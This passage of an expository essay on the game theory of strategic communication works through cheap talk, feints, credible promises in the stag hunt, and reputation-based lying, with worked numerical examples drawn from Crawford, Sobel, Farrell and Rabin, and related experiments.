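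Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all games of this type. Let *u*(*p*) be what the informed player would earn by ignoring their knowledge when the opponent gives table A probability *p*. The informed player can use their moves to split the opponent's belief into several possible beliefs that average *p*. The value of the repeated game is the highest average of *u* from any such split. In the game where secrecy is best, *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest in the middle, so any split lowers the average. In the game where openness is best, *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), so at *p* = 1/2 a complete split raises the average from −1/4 to 0. In the third game, *u* is 0 at *p* = 1/2 but 1 at both 1/4 and 3/4, so splitting the belief between those two values raises the average from 0 to 1.

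So a player can benefit from revealing information, even in a zero-sum game. This doesn't contradict the result about cheap talk, which only compares a game with talk to the same game without it. Adding messages to the repeated game wouldn't change its value, which already accounts for everything that moves can reveal.

### Feints

Armies also mislead each other with actions that use up resources. In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee (2006) model an attacker who divides one unit of resources between two targets, one of which matters more to the attacker. The defender sees a noisy signal of where the larger force is and then divides one unit of defenses. The game isn't exactly zero-sum, mainly because the defender may dislike risk, but the attacker loses whenever the defender guards the right place.

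In this model the defender can't just ignore the signal. If the defender did, the attacker would stop diverting resources from the real target to the decoy. The signal would then reveal the real target, so the defender should pay attention to it. In equilibrium, therefore, the signal is usually informative, and the attacker uses some resources to distort it.

How much force the attacker sends to the decoy depends on how good the defender's signal is. If the signal is poor, the attacker always makes a small feint and sends most of the force to the real target. If the signal is good, small feints don't work, and the defender would easily see through a large feint made every time. The attacker therefore randomizes, sometimes sending everything to the real target and sometimes sending more than half to the decoy.

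If an attacker cares about only one of two targets, its payoff can be measured as the attacking force there minus the defending force. When the signal is nearly useless, the defender splits evenly and the attacker gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. When the signal almost always shows which attacking force is larger, the defender puts 3/4 of its force at the place indicated. An all-out attack then earns 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and a feint that sends just over half the force to the decoy earns about the same, 1/2 − 1/4. The attacker gets nothing if the signal is between these extremes and names each target with probability equal to that target's share of the attacking force. Better detection therefore hurts the attacker only up to a point. Beyond that it helps, because the attacker can more reliably mislead the defender while keeping almost half the force for the real target.

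Hendricks and McAfee use the Allied invasion of France in 1944 as an example of a small feint. The Allies planned to land in Normandy but wanted the Germans to expect them at the Pas de Calais. They invented an army group under General Patton, placed inflatable tanks and plywood aircraft near Dover, and broadcast fake radio traffic for it. They also dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. Nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the landings began.

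### Opponents who take words literally

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, starts from the same campaign but treats the dummy army as a message that cost almost nothing, which is roughly true of the rubber tanks, though not of the bombs. On that reading, the Germans should have ignored it. A second puzzle is why the Allies, if they expected to be believed, didn't pretend to aim for Normandy and then attack Calais, which was the better place to land if it was undefended.

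Crawford's answer is that some players don't reason all the way to an equilibrium. They start from the literal meaning of the message and take only a few steps from there. The simplest receiver believes the message, so a sender who expects this lies. A receiver who expects the lie does the opposite of what the message suggests, and a sender who expects that response tells the truth to fool the receiver. There are also sophisticated players, who know how common each type is and respond as well as possible.

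Crawford finds an example of deception by a truthful signal in the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The general Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy Cao Cao thinks the fires are a ruse, chooses that road and is caught.

The prize game shows how many literal-minded opponents a liar needs. Let *c* be the share of receivers who are credulous and always go to the side the sender names. The rest are sophisticated, so if the sender always names the wrong side, they go to the other one. The sender wins 1 from each credulous receiver and loses 1 to each sophisticated one, for an average of

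*c* − (1 − *c*) = 2*c* − 1.

Lying every time therefore benefits the sender only if more than half of receivers are credulous. The sender's average payoff is 0.4 if 70 percent are credulous and −0.4 if only 30 percent are, in which case the sender would do better to babble.

When credulous receivers are in the minority, the sophisticated ones protect them. If 30 percent are credulous, the sophisticated receivers in equilibrium follow the message 2/7 of the time and do the opposite otherwise. Receivers therefore follow it 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 50 percent of the time, so the sender does equally well by lying or telling the truth. The sender babbles, and even credulous receivers find the prize half the time. This matches Crawford's finding that when sophisticated players are common enough, the outcome is the same as without messages.

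The threshold of one half depends on the other receivers anticipating the lie and using the message against the sender. If they ignored messages instead, they would find the prize half the time and the sender would break even against them. Each lie would then earn *c* on average, so even a few credulous receivers would make lying worthwhile.

The invasion is harder to analyze because the two targets are worth different amounts. Suppose that an undefended Calais is worth 1.5 to the Allies, an undefended Normandy is worth 1, a defended target is worth nothing, and the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. Suppose also that 60 percent of German commanders are literal-minded and 40 percent are sophisticated. Among Allied commanders, 40 percent are sophisticated and the other 60 percent each believe they can predict the enemy's reaction. This second group always attacks Calais because its members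 expect their message to draw the defenders to Normandy. Half of them announce Normandy, expecting the Germans to believe it, and half announce Calais, expecting the Germans to assume the opposite.

A sophisticated Allied commander does best to announce Calais and attack Normandy. The literal-minded Germans go to Calais because they believe the message. The sophisticated Germans go there too, even though they know that of every 70 commanders who announce Calais, 40 are really going to Normandy, because they would lose 30 × 1.5 = 45 by leaving Calais open and only 40 by leaving Normandy open. The Allied commander therefore wins 1 for certain. Announcing Normandy and attacking Calais would earn only 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, because the sophisticated Germans would be waiting at Calais. Without any messages, the value of the game to the Allies would be 0.6.

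This explains both puzzles, but the result depends on the share of Germans who are literal-minded. If it were more than two thirds, the sophisticated commander would do better by announcing Normandy and attacking Calais. Crawford says his own model never has a sensible equilibrium of that kind, but this simplified version does.

Whether the sophisticated Germans are deceived depends partly on what "deceived" means. Crawford originally wrote that rational players are not fooled, while Hendricks and McAfee say that a sophisticated receiver in the same model is sometimes fooled. In the example, the sophisticated Germans lose the battle, but they knew the odds and made the choice with the higher expected payoff.

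For any of this to matter, there must be enough opponents who don't reason their way to equilibrium, and experiments suggest that such people are common. Crawford describes a betting game by Isabelle Brocas and colleagues with three equally likely states, in which each player learns only part of the truth. Anyone who refuses to bet gets 10, and so does the other player. If both accept, they get these payoffs:

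| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

Player 1 learns whether the state is C, and player 2 learns whether it is A. A player 1 who knows only that the state isn't C might expect an average of (25 + 5)/2 = 15 and accept the bet. But player 2 would refuse in state A, so the bet would go ahead only in state B, where player 1 gets 5. Player 1 should therefore refuse, and player 2, who can now win nothing in state B, should refuse in state C. In the sensible equilibrium, nobody bets. About half of the subjects bet anyway, so many of them paid too little attention to what the other player's willingness to bet revealed.

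There is less evidence about plain messages between opponents. In the Brazilian master's thesis *A influência da comunicação no processo decisório em jogos de soma-zero*, Hosokawa (2020) tested them in a zero-sum penalty-kick game. Written messages changed the choices of both senders and receivers, and the effect was stronger when the message contained a promise. In equilibrium theory, players have no reason to believe an opponent's promise. But these changes don't by themselves show that anyone gained, since a player can respond to a message and still be just as hard to predict.

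## How much can a speaker with partly shared interests credibly say?

When a sender and a receiver partly share interests, the sender can gain by informing the receiver. How much the sender can credibly say depends on how far apart their preferred actions are. Crawford and Sobel worked out this relationship for facts that lie on a scale.

### A budget request

Suppose a project needs a budget of *t*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The head of the department, who is the sender, knows *t*. Head office, the receiver, doesn't know *t* and sets the budget *a*. Head office wants *a* to equal *t*, while the department wants *t* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Both players know *b*, and each loses the square of the distance between the budget and the one they wanted:

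receiver's loss = (*a* − *t*)²

sender's loss = (*a* − *t* − *b*)²

If the project needs 0.50 and the bias is 0.04, both players prefer a budget of 0.52 to one of 0.90, but they disagree about whether 0.50 is better than 0.54. With squared losses, a receiver who knows only that *t* lies in some range does best to choose its midpoint.

Full honesty can't be an equilibrium here. If head office granted every request, a department that needed 0.50 would ask for 0.54. If head office expected this and subtracted 0.04, the department would ask for 0.58. Farrell and Rabin make the general point that if the receiver discounts every claim by *c*, the sender can add *b* + *c*. Any code that revealed the exact need would let a department that needs *t* pass for one that needs *t* + *b*, so full honesty fails for any positive bias.

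Honesty fails so easily because the department can exaggerate by exactly the amount it likes. Suppose instead that the need can only be 0, 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. The smallest possible exaggeration is then 0.25, which brings the department closer to its ideal than honesty does only if *b* is greater than 1/8. With Wolitzky's bias of 3/16, a department that needs nothing would miss its ideal by 3/16 if it were honest, but by only 1/16 if it claimed to need 0.25.

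### Why the sender names only a range

When the department can obtain either of two budgets in equilibrium by choosing its message, it prefers the one closer to its ideal, *t* + *b*. It is indifferent at only one need, *x*, where *x* + *b* is halfway between the two budgets. It prefers the smaller budget when the need is below *x* and the larger one when the need is above *x*. The needs that lead to the same budget therefore form an unbroken range, and head office learns from the message only which range the need is in.

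These budgets must also be at least 2*b* apart. Head office grants the smaller one only for needs up to *x*, so it is at most *x*, and therefore at least *b* below the ideal of a department at the boundary. That ideal is halfway between the two budgets, so the larger one is at least *b* above it. Only a limited number of budgets can therefore fit between 0 and 1. This spacing makes honesty possible again. As Farrell and Rabin explain, a sender limited to a few vague claims may find that the next one up exaggerates too much to be tempting.

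The same reasoning determines the lengths of the ranges. Let the ranges just below and just above *x* have lengths *L* and *M*. Head office grants their midpoints, *x* − *L*/2 and *x* + *M*/2. The point halfway between these budgets is *x* + (*M* − *L*)/4, and it must equal *x* + *b*. So

*M* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it, so high claims are vaguer than low ones. This makes sense for a sender who is known to want more. If a large request brought only a slightly bigger budget than a smaller request, departments with lower needs would make it too.

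### How many ranges fit

If there are *N* ranges and the shortest has length *L*, their lengths add up to *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *L* must be positive, *N* ranges are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, who used this game to test language models, give the largest possible *N* as

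−1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up to a whole number.

| Bias *b* | Formula before rounding | Most ranges | Boundaries between ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.59 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 |
| 0.04 | 3.07 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 |
| 0.08 | 2.05 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 |
| 0.12 | 1.60 | 2 | 0.260 |

The department can credibly distinguish two ranges of need only if 4*b* is less than 1. Once the bias reaches 1/4, the department would make its larger request even if it needed nothing, so babbling is the only equilibrium and the department can't credibly say anything about its need. This happens even though the players still have a good deal in common, since both want projects that need more to get more.

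The case *b* = 0.04 shows how an equilibrium works. The shortest range has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each of the others is 0.16 longer than the one before:

| Need | Length of range | Budget granted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 |
| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 |

A department that needs 0.18 wants 0.22. It is indifferent between getting 0.095 and 0.345, because each is 0.125 away from what it wants. A department that needs 0.17 wants 0.21. If it reports honestly, it gets 0.095, which is 0.115 too little. If it claims to be in the next range up, it gets 0.345, which is 0.135 too much. The lie would leave it further from what it wants, so it tells the truth.

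### Which equilibrium to expect

There are also equilibria with fewer ranges, all the way down to the single range of babbling. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, note that in this model there is exactly one equilibrium outcome for each number of ranges up to the maximum, and that both players do better on average when there are more ranges. (The original proof that every smaller number is possible contained an error, which Wolitzky says Kandori and Kono corrected in 2019.)

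One argument for expecting the most informative equilibrium is based on whether a department that needs nothing would rather say so. Head office should believe it, since no department wants to look less needy than it is. With a bias of 0.04, this department wants a budget of 0.04, so if it admits its need is zero and gets 0, it ends up 0.04 short. Under babbling it gets 0.5, so it would much rather admit it. In the equilibrium with three ranges, the lowest budget is 0.087, which is 0.047 too high, so it would still rather admit it. With four ranges, it gets 0.005, which is only 0.035 too low, so it would rather keep that budget. An equilibrium passes the test if this department doesn't prefer to reveal its need. Wolitzky credits the test to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, who showed that in this model only the equilibrium with the most ranges passes.

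Gordon and colleagues reach the same equilibrium through learning. They assume that the messages have an agreed order, so that a higher message never indicates a lower need. If the players keep adjusting to each other's latest strategy, they converge on the most informative equilibrium. The senders end up using only the highest messages, which inflates their requests, but the receiver can still tell the ranges of need apart.

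However, the less informative equilibrium is sometimes more plausible. In an example by Farrell and Rabin, Sally knows which of two tasks a firm should do. If she tells the firm, it will hire her for that task and she will get a payoff of 2. If she doesn't, it will hire her as a manager to choose the task herself, and she will get 3. She reveals the task in one equilibrium, but only because the firm interprets anything she could say as naming one of the tasks. In any real language, Sally could say "I won't tell you", and the firm would understand her. A department that wants to be believed has no similar reason to stay silent.

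### What vagueness costs

When the need is in a range of length *L*, head office's average loss is *L*²/12. Its overall average loss is therefore the sum of *L*³/12 over all the ranges, which is 0.0132 when the bias is 0.04. The department's average loss is larger by *b*², because the budget is correct on average and so averages *b* less than the department's ideal. If the department couldn't lie, head office would always grant *t*, and the department would lose only *b*².

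| Bias *b* | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss | Sender's loss if unable to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

With a bias of 0.04, the ability to lie makes the department's average loss about nine times as large. It also doesn't raise the department's average budget, which is 0.5 in every row of the table, just as it would be under complete honesty.

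The department would therefore gain by giving up the ability to lie if it could do so before learning what the project needs, but it might refuse afterwards. If the project needs 0.70, the department wants 0.74 and gets 0.755 in equilibrium, which it prefers to the 0.70 it would get by proving the need.

In this equilibrium the department is vague but does not deceive head office. It can truthfully state a range, and head office then knows that the need lies within it. Head office still makes mistakes, such as granting 0.755 to a project that needs 0.52, but these come from missing information rather than a false belief. If every department in the top range instead asks for 1, most of the requests are lies, but head office reads them as "more than 0.51" and grants the same 0.755. All of this depends on head office fully allowing for the department's motives, because a credulous head office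 would grant whatever the department asked for.

### A seller who always wants to sell

The department at least wants a smaller budget when its project needs less, but a salesperson may want a sale whatever the product is like. If such a salesperson had only one product to sell, they would always make whichever claim sells best, so buyers would learn nothing from it.

But Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that two products are enough to make talk useful. Suppose the quality of each product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and only the seller knows both qualities. The buyer will buy at most one product. The value to the buyer of buying nothing is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the seller doesn't know it. The seller gets 1 for selling either product and 0 otherwise.

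Without talk, the buyer expects either product to have a quality of 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which product is better, the chance of a sale rises to 2/3, because the better of two such products has an average quality of 2/3. The seller has no reason to name the wrong product, since that would also produce a sale with probability 2/3. The buyer's average payoff rises too, from 0.625 to about 0.722.

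The statement is credible because it raises the buyer's opinion of one product while lowering the expected quality of the other to 1/3. A seller who earned more on one of the products would be tempted to recommend that one every time. Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that some other comparison would then be credible, as long as the receiver knows the sender's preferences and those preferences don't depend on the facts.

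Their example is a news network that wants its audience to think two political scandals are serious, but cares four times as much about the first. The network would always say that the first scandal is worse. Suppose it instead reports whether the seriousness of the second scandal exceeds a bar that rises slightly with the seriousness of the first. If each scandal's seriousness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a bar of 0.5 + 0.36 × (first scandal − 0.5) roughly balances the network's incentives. Reporting that the second scandal exceeds the bar changes the audience's estimates for the first and second scandals from 0.50 each to about 0.44 and 0.74. Reporting that it doesn't changes them to about 0.56 and 0.26. The network values both results equally, since 4 × 0.44 + 0.74 and 4 × 0.56 + 0.26 are both 2.5.

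This balance may be delicate. Wolitzky points out that the sender is indifferent between the messages, so even a small private preference could determine what it says. A seller who secretly gets a slightly larger bonus on one product would always name that product. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that some communication is still possible if the sender probably has the expected preferences, or if there are only a few possible sets of preferences and enough separate issues to discuss. In the two-product example, a slight dislike of lying would also break the tie in favor of honesty.

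Credible talk can also hurt the speaker. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider an auction in which the seller can say which of an object's two qualities is stronger, and bidders differ in how much they care about each. The seller's statement raises some bids and lowers others, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. In their example, the average price is 0.5 if the seller says nothing. If the seller talks, it is about 0.44 with two bidders, 0.5 with three and 0.53 with four.

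Equilibrium can even include some successful lies, as in an example by Lipnowski and Ravid that Wolitzky describes. In an investment version of the example, one of two projects is sound, either the small one or the large one, with equal probability. An adviser knows which, and gets 1 if a client invests in the small project, 2 if the client invests in the large one, and 0 if the client invests in neither. The client gains 1/3 by choosing the sound project and loses 1 by choosing the other, so the client will invest in a project only if at least 3/4 sure it is sound.

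In the adviser's best equilibrium, it recommends the large project whenever that project is sound, and one time in three when it isn't. A client who hears "large" is then 3/4 sure that the large project is sound, and invests half the time. One in six of all recommendations is a lie, and half of those lies lead the client into the wrong project. Lying gains the adviser no more than honesty would, because its average payoff is 1 from either recommendation. An adviser who couldn't lie would average 1.5. One who could commit in advance to lying exactly this often would average 5/3, because the client could then safely follow every recommendation.

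### Can the listener believe a promise?

A promise is self-committing if the speaker would keep it once it is believed, and self-signaling if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true. According to Lo's *Language and Coordination Games* (2007), Farrell thought a self-committing promise should be enough for the players to coordinate, while Aumann thought it also had to be self-signaling.

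In each table below, the speaker chooses the row and the listener chooses the column. The first is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Listener works | Listener slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker works | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Speaker slacks | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

"I will work hard" fails both tests. A selfish listener also does better by slacking even if they believe it, so a false promise helps the speaker only if the listener is willing to return a favor. Farrell and Rabin note that many people are, and that in experiments with moderate stakes they often behave as if they wanted to cooperate whenever the other player does.

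Now suppose that two food trucks must choose sides of a square. They sell nothing if they choose the same side, and the left side is better for business:

| | Listener goes left | Listener goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker goes left | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Speaker goes right | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

"I'm going left" passes both tests. If the listener believes it and goes right, the speaker does best to go left. A speaker who planned to go right wouldn't want the listener to believe it, because both trucks would end up on the right and earn 0. The players disagree about who should have the left side, but neither has a reason to lie about where they are going.

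The conflict matters more when both trucks can talk. If both announce "left" at once, they are no better coordinated than before, which Farrell and Rabin compare to two people shuffling from side to side on a sidewalk. Without talk, each truck in the symmetric equilibrium goes left two thirds of the time and earns an average of 2/3. Suppose both make one simultaneous announcement, follow the announcements if they differ, and otherwise choose as they would have without talk. Each then announces "left" 80 percent of the time and earns an average of about 0.93. If only one truck could speak, the two would average 1.5. Farrell and Rabin cite a result by Rabin that with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what they would get by giving in, which here is 1.

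### The dispute over the stag hunt

The two tests give different answers in the stag hunt:

| | Listener hunts stag | Listener hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Speaker hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing but not self-signaling. For this reason, Aumann concluded in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that players learn nothing even from an agreement to hunt stag.

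Aumann's argument is stronger because hunting stag is risky. If *p* is the probability that the other player hunts stag, hunting stag yields 9*p* on average and hunting rabbits yields 7 + *p*, so stag is better only if *p* is at least 7/8. A speaker who thinks the message has an 80 percent chance of persuading the other player to hunt stag does better to send it and then hunt rabbits. John Harsanyi had earlier used both high payoffs and low risk to predict which equilibrium players would choose, but he wrote in 1995 that the argument had persuaded him to use only risk.

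However, a speaker who is sure that the listener will believe the message has no reason to depart from the plan it states. The speaker is tempted to do so only when they doubt that the message will work. The payoffs are consistent with both players expecting the message to work or both expecting it to fail, and either expectation fulfills itself. Farrell thought the message's credibility might depend on whether the speaker chooses a move before or after talking. If the speaker has already chosen, Aumann's criticism is convincing, because the speaker only has to decide what they would like the listener to think. If the speaker talks first, the outcome is less clear.

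Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona. In each round, one player in a pair marked a written message announcing a move. Charness used three versions of the stag hunt, one of which had the payoffs above multiplied by ten, and also ran the prisoner's dilemma for comparison:

| Game and order of play | Both chose the cooperative move |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt, message before move | 86% |
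| Stag hunt, move before message | 38% |
| Stag hunt, no messages | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before move | 2% |

When the message came first, 95 percent of senders announced stag, and about 94 percent of those then hunted it. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 rounds and kept the promise in only 7 of them. The students were clearly willing to break their word, so honesty alone doesn't explain why they kept it in the stag hunt.

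These results are hard to reconcile with Aumann's claim that the message carries no information. They also support Farrell's point about timing, although groups varied widely when the move came before the message. Two of the six groups in that version hunted stag almost all the time, two soon gave it up and two remained mixed. The difference between that version and the one without messages was not significant on the strictest statistical test.

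Aumann's condition still seems to matter in some settings. Charness also describes an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages. With payoffs like those above, players hunted stag only 50 percent of the time after both had announced it. The figure was 96 percent in a version where a rabbit hunter got the same payoff whatever the other player did, so that nobody could gain by falsely announcing stag. But when Charness used the payoffs from these two games with a single written message, the results differed little. Messages therefore appear to work less reliably when the sender has a reason to mislead, but they can still help.

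In an example from Farrell and Rabin, two competing firms agree to restrict output, and each threatens to return to normal production if the other cheats. Each may want to keep the agreement if the other does, but even a firm that plans to cheat would like the other to restrict output. Antitrust law still forbids such conversations, which suggests that they sometimes work.

Theorists have also disagreed about what happens when players can talk at length or learn over time. Jamison finds that unlimited talk leads to an efficient equilibrium if players meet some minimal conditions for finding each other's messages credible. Others have studied populations in which more successful strategies spread. Suppose everyone hunts rabbits, and a few newcomers start using a new message to recognize each other. They hunt stag together and rabbits with everyone else, so they do better than the rest and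 their strategy spreads. But this only works if nobody else is using that message. If the rabbit hunters already send every available message at random, the newcomers can't recognize each other, and they risk getting 0 if they hunt stag. Banerjee and Weibull (2000), in *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games*, proved that both the good and the bad equilibrium can resist small groups of newcomers, so a population that can talk may still keep hunting rabbits.

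## Why does partial trust make lying profitable?

Head office knew exactly how far the department's interests differed from its own, so exaggerating got the department nowhere. A sender has a better chance of deceiving a rational receiver who isn't sure what the sender wants. A short argument suggests that successful lies should be most common when interests agree on some occasions and conflict on others:

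1. A lie pays only if the receiver believes it.
2. A rational receiver believes a message only if messages of that kind are usually true.
3. Messages are usually true only where the interests of sender and receiver usually agree.
4. A sender has a motive to lie only where their interests sometimes conflict.

The first three premises rule out successful lies under full conflict, and the fourth rules them out under full agreement. Any successful lie must therefore occur somewhere between these extremes.

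The first premise is nearly true by definition, because a sender can't deceive a receiver who doesn't believe them (Eilat and Neeman, 2023). Kongming did fool a disbelieving Cao Cao with his campfires, but the fires signaled the truth, and a lie would have sent Cao Cao to safety. The other premises are less strict. What counts as "usually" depends on what the receiver stands to lose. Penalties or a dislike of lying can keep even an opponent honest, and a sender who shares all of the receiver's goals may still lie to protect a reputation.

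### A friend or an enemy

This made-up example is simpler than the published models. As in the earlier prize game, only the sender knows which side the prize is on. With probability *p*, the sender is a friend, who wants the receiver to find the prize and always tells the truth. Otherwise, the sender is an enemy, who wants the receiver to miss it. The receiver can't tell which. The receiver earns 1 for picking the correct side, 0 for picking the wrong side, and 0.7 for taking a safe option. The enemy earns 1 minus the receiver's payoff.

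If enemies always lie, a receiver who follows the advice earns *p* on average. When *p* is below 0.7, the safe option is better, so the receiver ignores the advice and no lie succeeds. (If *p* is below 0.3, enemies must sometimes tell the truth, or the receiver would gain by doing the opposite of what they say.) When *p* is above 0.7, the receiver follows the advice and every lie succeeds:

| Share of friends *p* | Receiver's choice | Successful lies, as a share of all messages | Receiver's average payoff |
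|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe option | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | Safe option | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | Follows the advice | 25% | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | Follows the advice | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1 | Follows the advice | 0 | 1.00 |

Successful lies peak at *p* = 0.7, where they make up up to 30 percent of messages. A receiver at *p* = 0.75 knows that a quarter of the advice is false and is still right to follow it.

The jump at 0.7 is sharp because every receiver has the same safe option. Suppose the safe option's value varies evenly across receivers from 0.5 to 1. When *p* is above 0.5, a share 2*p* − 1 of them follow the advice, and successful lies make up (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) of all messages. That share is 8 percent at *p* = 0.6, peaks at 12.5 percent at 0.75, and falls back to 8 percent at 0.9. It rises and then falls because, as friends become more common, each lie is more likely to work but there are fewer liars.

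The same numbers apply to a single sender whose interests match the receiver's in a fraction *p* of cases, as long as the receiver can't tell which cases those are. A receiver who could tell would follow the advice only in those cases, so no lie would succeed.

### Why an enemy doesn't ration its lies

At *p* = 0.6, enemies seem to lose by lying too often. If they told the truth a quarter of the time, 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 70 percent of messages would be true, just enough for the receiver to follow them. Each enemy would then average 0.75, compared with 0.3 when the receiver plays safe.

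But the receiver sees only one message, not the plan behind it. If the receiver will follow the message, a lie earns the enemy 1 and the truth earns 0, so the enemy would lie every time. The receiver knows this and plays safe. Above 0.7, the receiver follows the advice anyway, so the enemy has no reason to tell the truth.

An enemy who could commit to the plan would therefore do better. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies senders who can commit only partly. In one of its examples, a central bank issues a report that is right three quarters of the time, and a favorable report makes a firm just confident enough to invest the full amount. If there is a one-in-three chance that the country's leader dictated a favorable report regardless of the facts, the firm is only 5/8 sure that conditions are good after reading one, and it no longer invests the full amount.

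### Telling the truth until it matters

An enemy can benefit from being honest with a receiver it will meet again. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who is unsure of the sender's motives and can judge them only by past conduct. Senders become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. In Crawford's summary, enemies tell the truth until a sufficiently important opportunity to lie comes along, then exploit the reputation they have built.

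Two rounds of the friend-or-enemy game are enough to show this. Suppose the second round is worth five times as much as the first, and the receiver learns after the first round whether the message was true. A lie in the first round exposes the enemy, so the receiver plays safe in the second, where the enemy gets 5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

When *p* = 0.75, an enemy who lies at once earns 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. An enemy who tells the truth first earns nothing in that round, but keeps the receiver's trust and earns 5 by lying in the second round. Every enemy therefore waits, and the receiver learns nothing from the first message about who sent it. Waiting is better whenever the second round is worth more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times the first.

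Repetition also makes lies possible where a single round allowed none. At *p* = 0.6, the enemy in equilibrium tells the truth in the first round with probability 9/14. About 86 percent of first messages are then true, so the receiver follows them, and the remaining one in seven are successful lies. A true first message raises the probability that the sender is a friend from 0.6 to 0.7, where the receiver is indifferent and follows the second message 2/7 of the time. Waiting therefore earns the enemy 5 × (2/7 × 1 + 5/7 × 0.3) = 2.5, the same as lying at once. With two rounds like these, the receiver trusts the first message whenever *p* is above 0.49.

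Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested a longer version of Sobel's game, which they compare to a German operation in the Second World War. The Germans captured radio transmitters from the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and used them to send Moscow accurate and important information, probably to keep its trust until a false report would matter most. The network's captured leader managed to warn Moscow. A waiter called Vincent would use a gentler version of the tactic, steering the first guest at a large table to a cheaper starter and later recommending the most expensive wine.

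In the experiment, each receiver faced the same sender for twenty rounds and found out after each round whether the message had been true. The fifth round counted five times as much as the others. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth, and the rest were people paid to mislead. Receivers chose a number between 0 and 1, so they could trust a message partly. In equilibrium, about 14 percent of the human senders should tell the truth four times and lie in the fifth round. If more senders did this, they wouldn't gain from it, because receivers would expect the lie and would also believe the earlier true messages, which would cost the senders money.

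In fact, about 28 percent used it, and they earned more than other senders. Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by supposing that three quarters of the subjects reasoned crudely. Receivers knew that human senders lied half the time overall. Suppose a receiver assumes that human senders have a 50 percent chance of lying in each round. After four true messages, this receiver raises the probability of facing a machine from 20 to 80 percent and sees only a 10 percent chance of a lie in the fifth round. If a quarter of the human senders are waiting until the fifth round to lie, the correct probability is 50 percent.

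Some results don't fit Sobel's theory or even the alternative. In equilibrium, halving the share of machines should reduce the use of the tactic from 14 to about 8 percent, but it made little difference. In a version of the experiment that Ettinger and Jehiel described in 2016, the game ended right after the important round. Only 5 percent of senders used the tactic in that version, although removing the later rounds should not affect what anyone does before them. Subjects who knew the senders' goals also learned somewhat with practice, so the 28 percent may partly reflect inexperience.

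### Liars who are never quite found out

In Sobel's model, an enemy can exploit a reputation only once, because a single false message reveals that the sender is an enemy. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to senders with imperfect information, such as company insiders and financial gurus, whose wrong forecasts might be honest mistakes.

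Suppose honest forecasters are right three quarters of the time, and dishonest ones report the opposite of what they know, so they are right a quarter of the time. If the public thinks a forecaster is honest with probability 0.9, one wrong forecast lowers that probability to 0.75, rather than to zero as in Sobel's model. One correct forecast then raises it back to 0.9. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain that they are dishonest.

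### When a friend lies

Sobel, Benabou and Laroque all assumed that well-meaning advisers tell the truth. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) let such advisers choose whether to lie and found that they may have a reason to do so.

In his main example, a social scientist has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. The policy maker she advises shares her goals and would take her view seriously. But a racist would give the same advice, so the policy maker would think her more likely to be racist and would discount her later advice on other policies. If those later decisions matter enough to her, she will recommend affirmative action against her own judgment.

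Morris's model has two rounds. In each, the truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser has information about it that may be wrong. The decision maker chooses a number as close as possible to the truth. Good advisers want the same thing, while bad ones always want a higher number, whatever the truth is. Suppose that the adviser's information is right three quarters of the time, that half of advisers are good, and that bad ones always say "1" while good ones report honestly. Morris's formulas then give the adviser's reputation after the first round:

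| Adviser's message | Truth turns out to be | Probability that the adviser is good |
|---|---|---|
| "0" | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| "1" | 1 | 0.43 |
| "1" | 0 | 0.20 |

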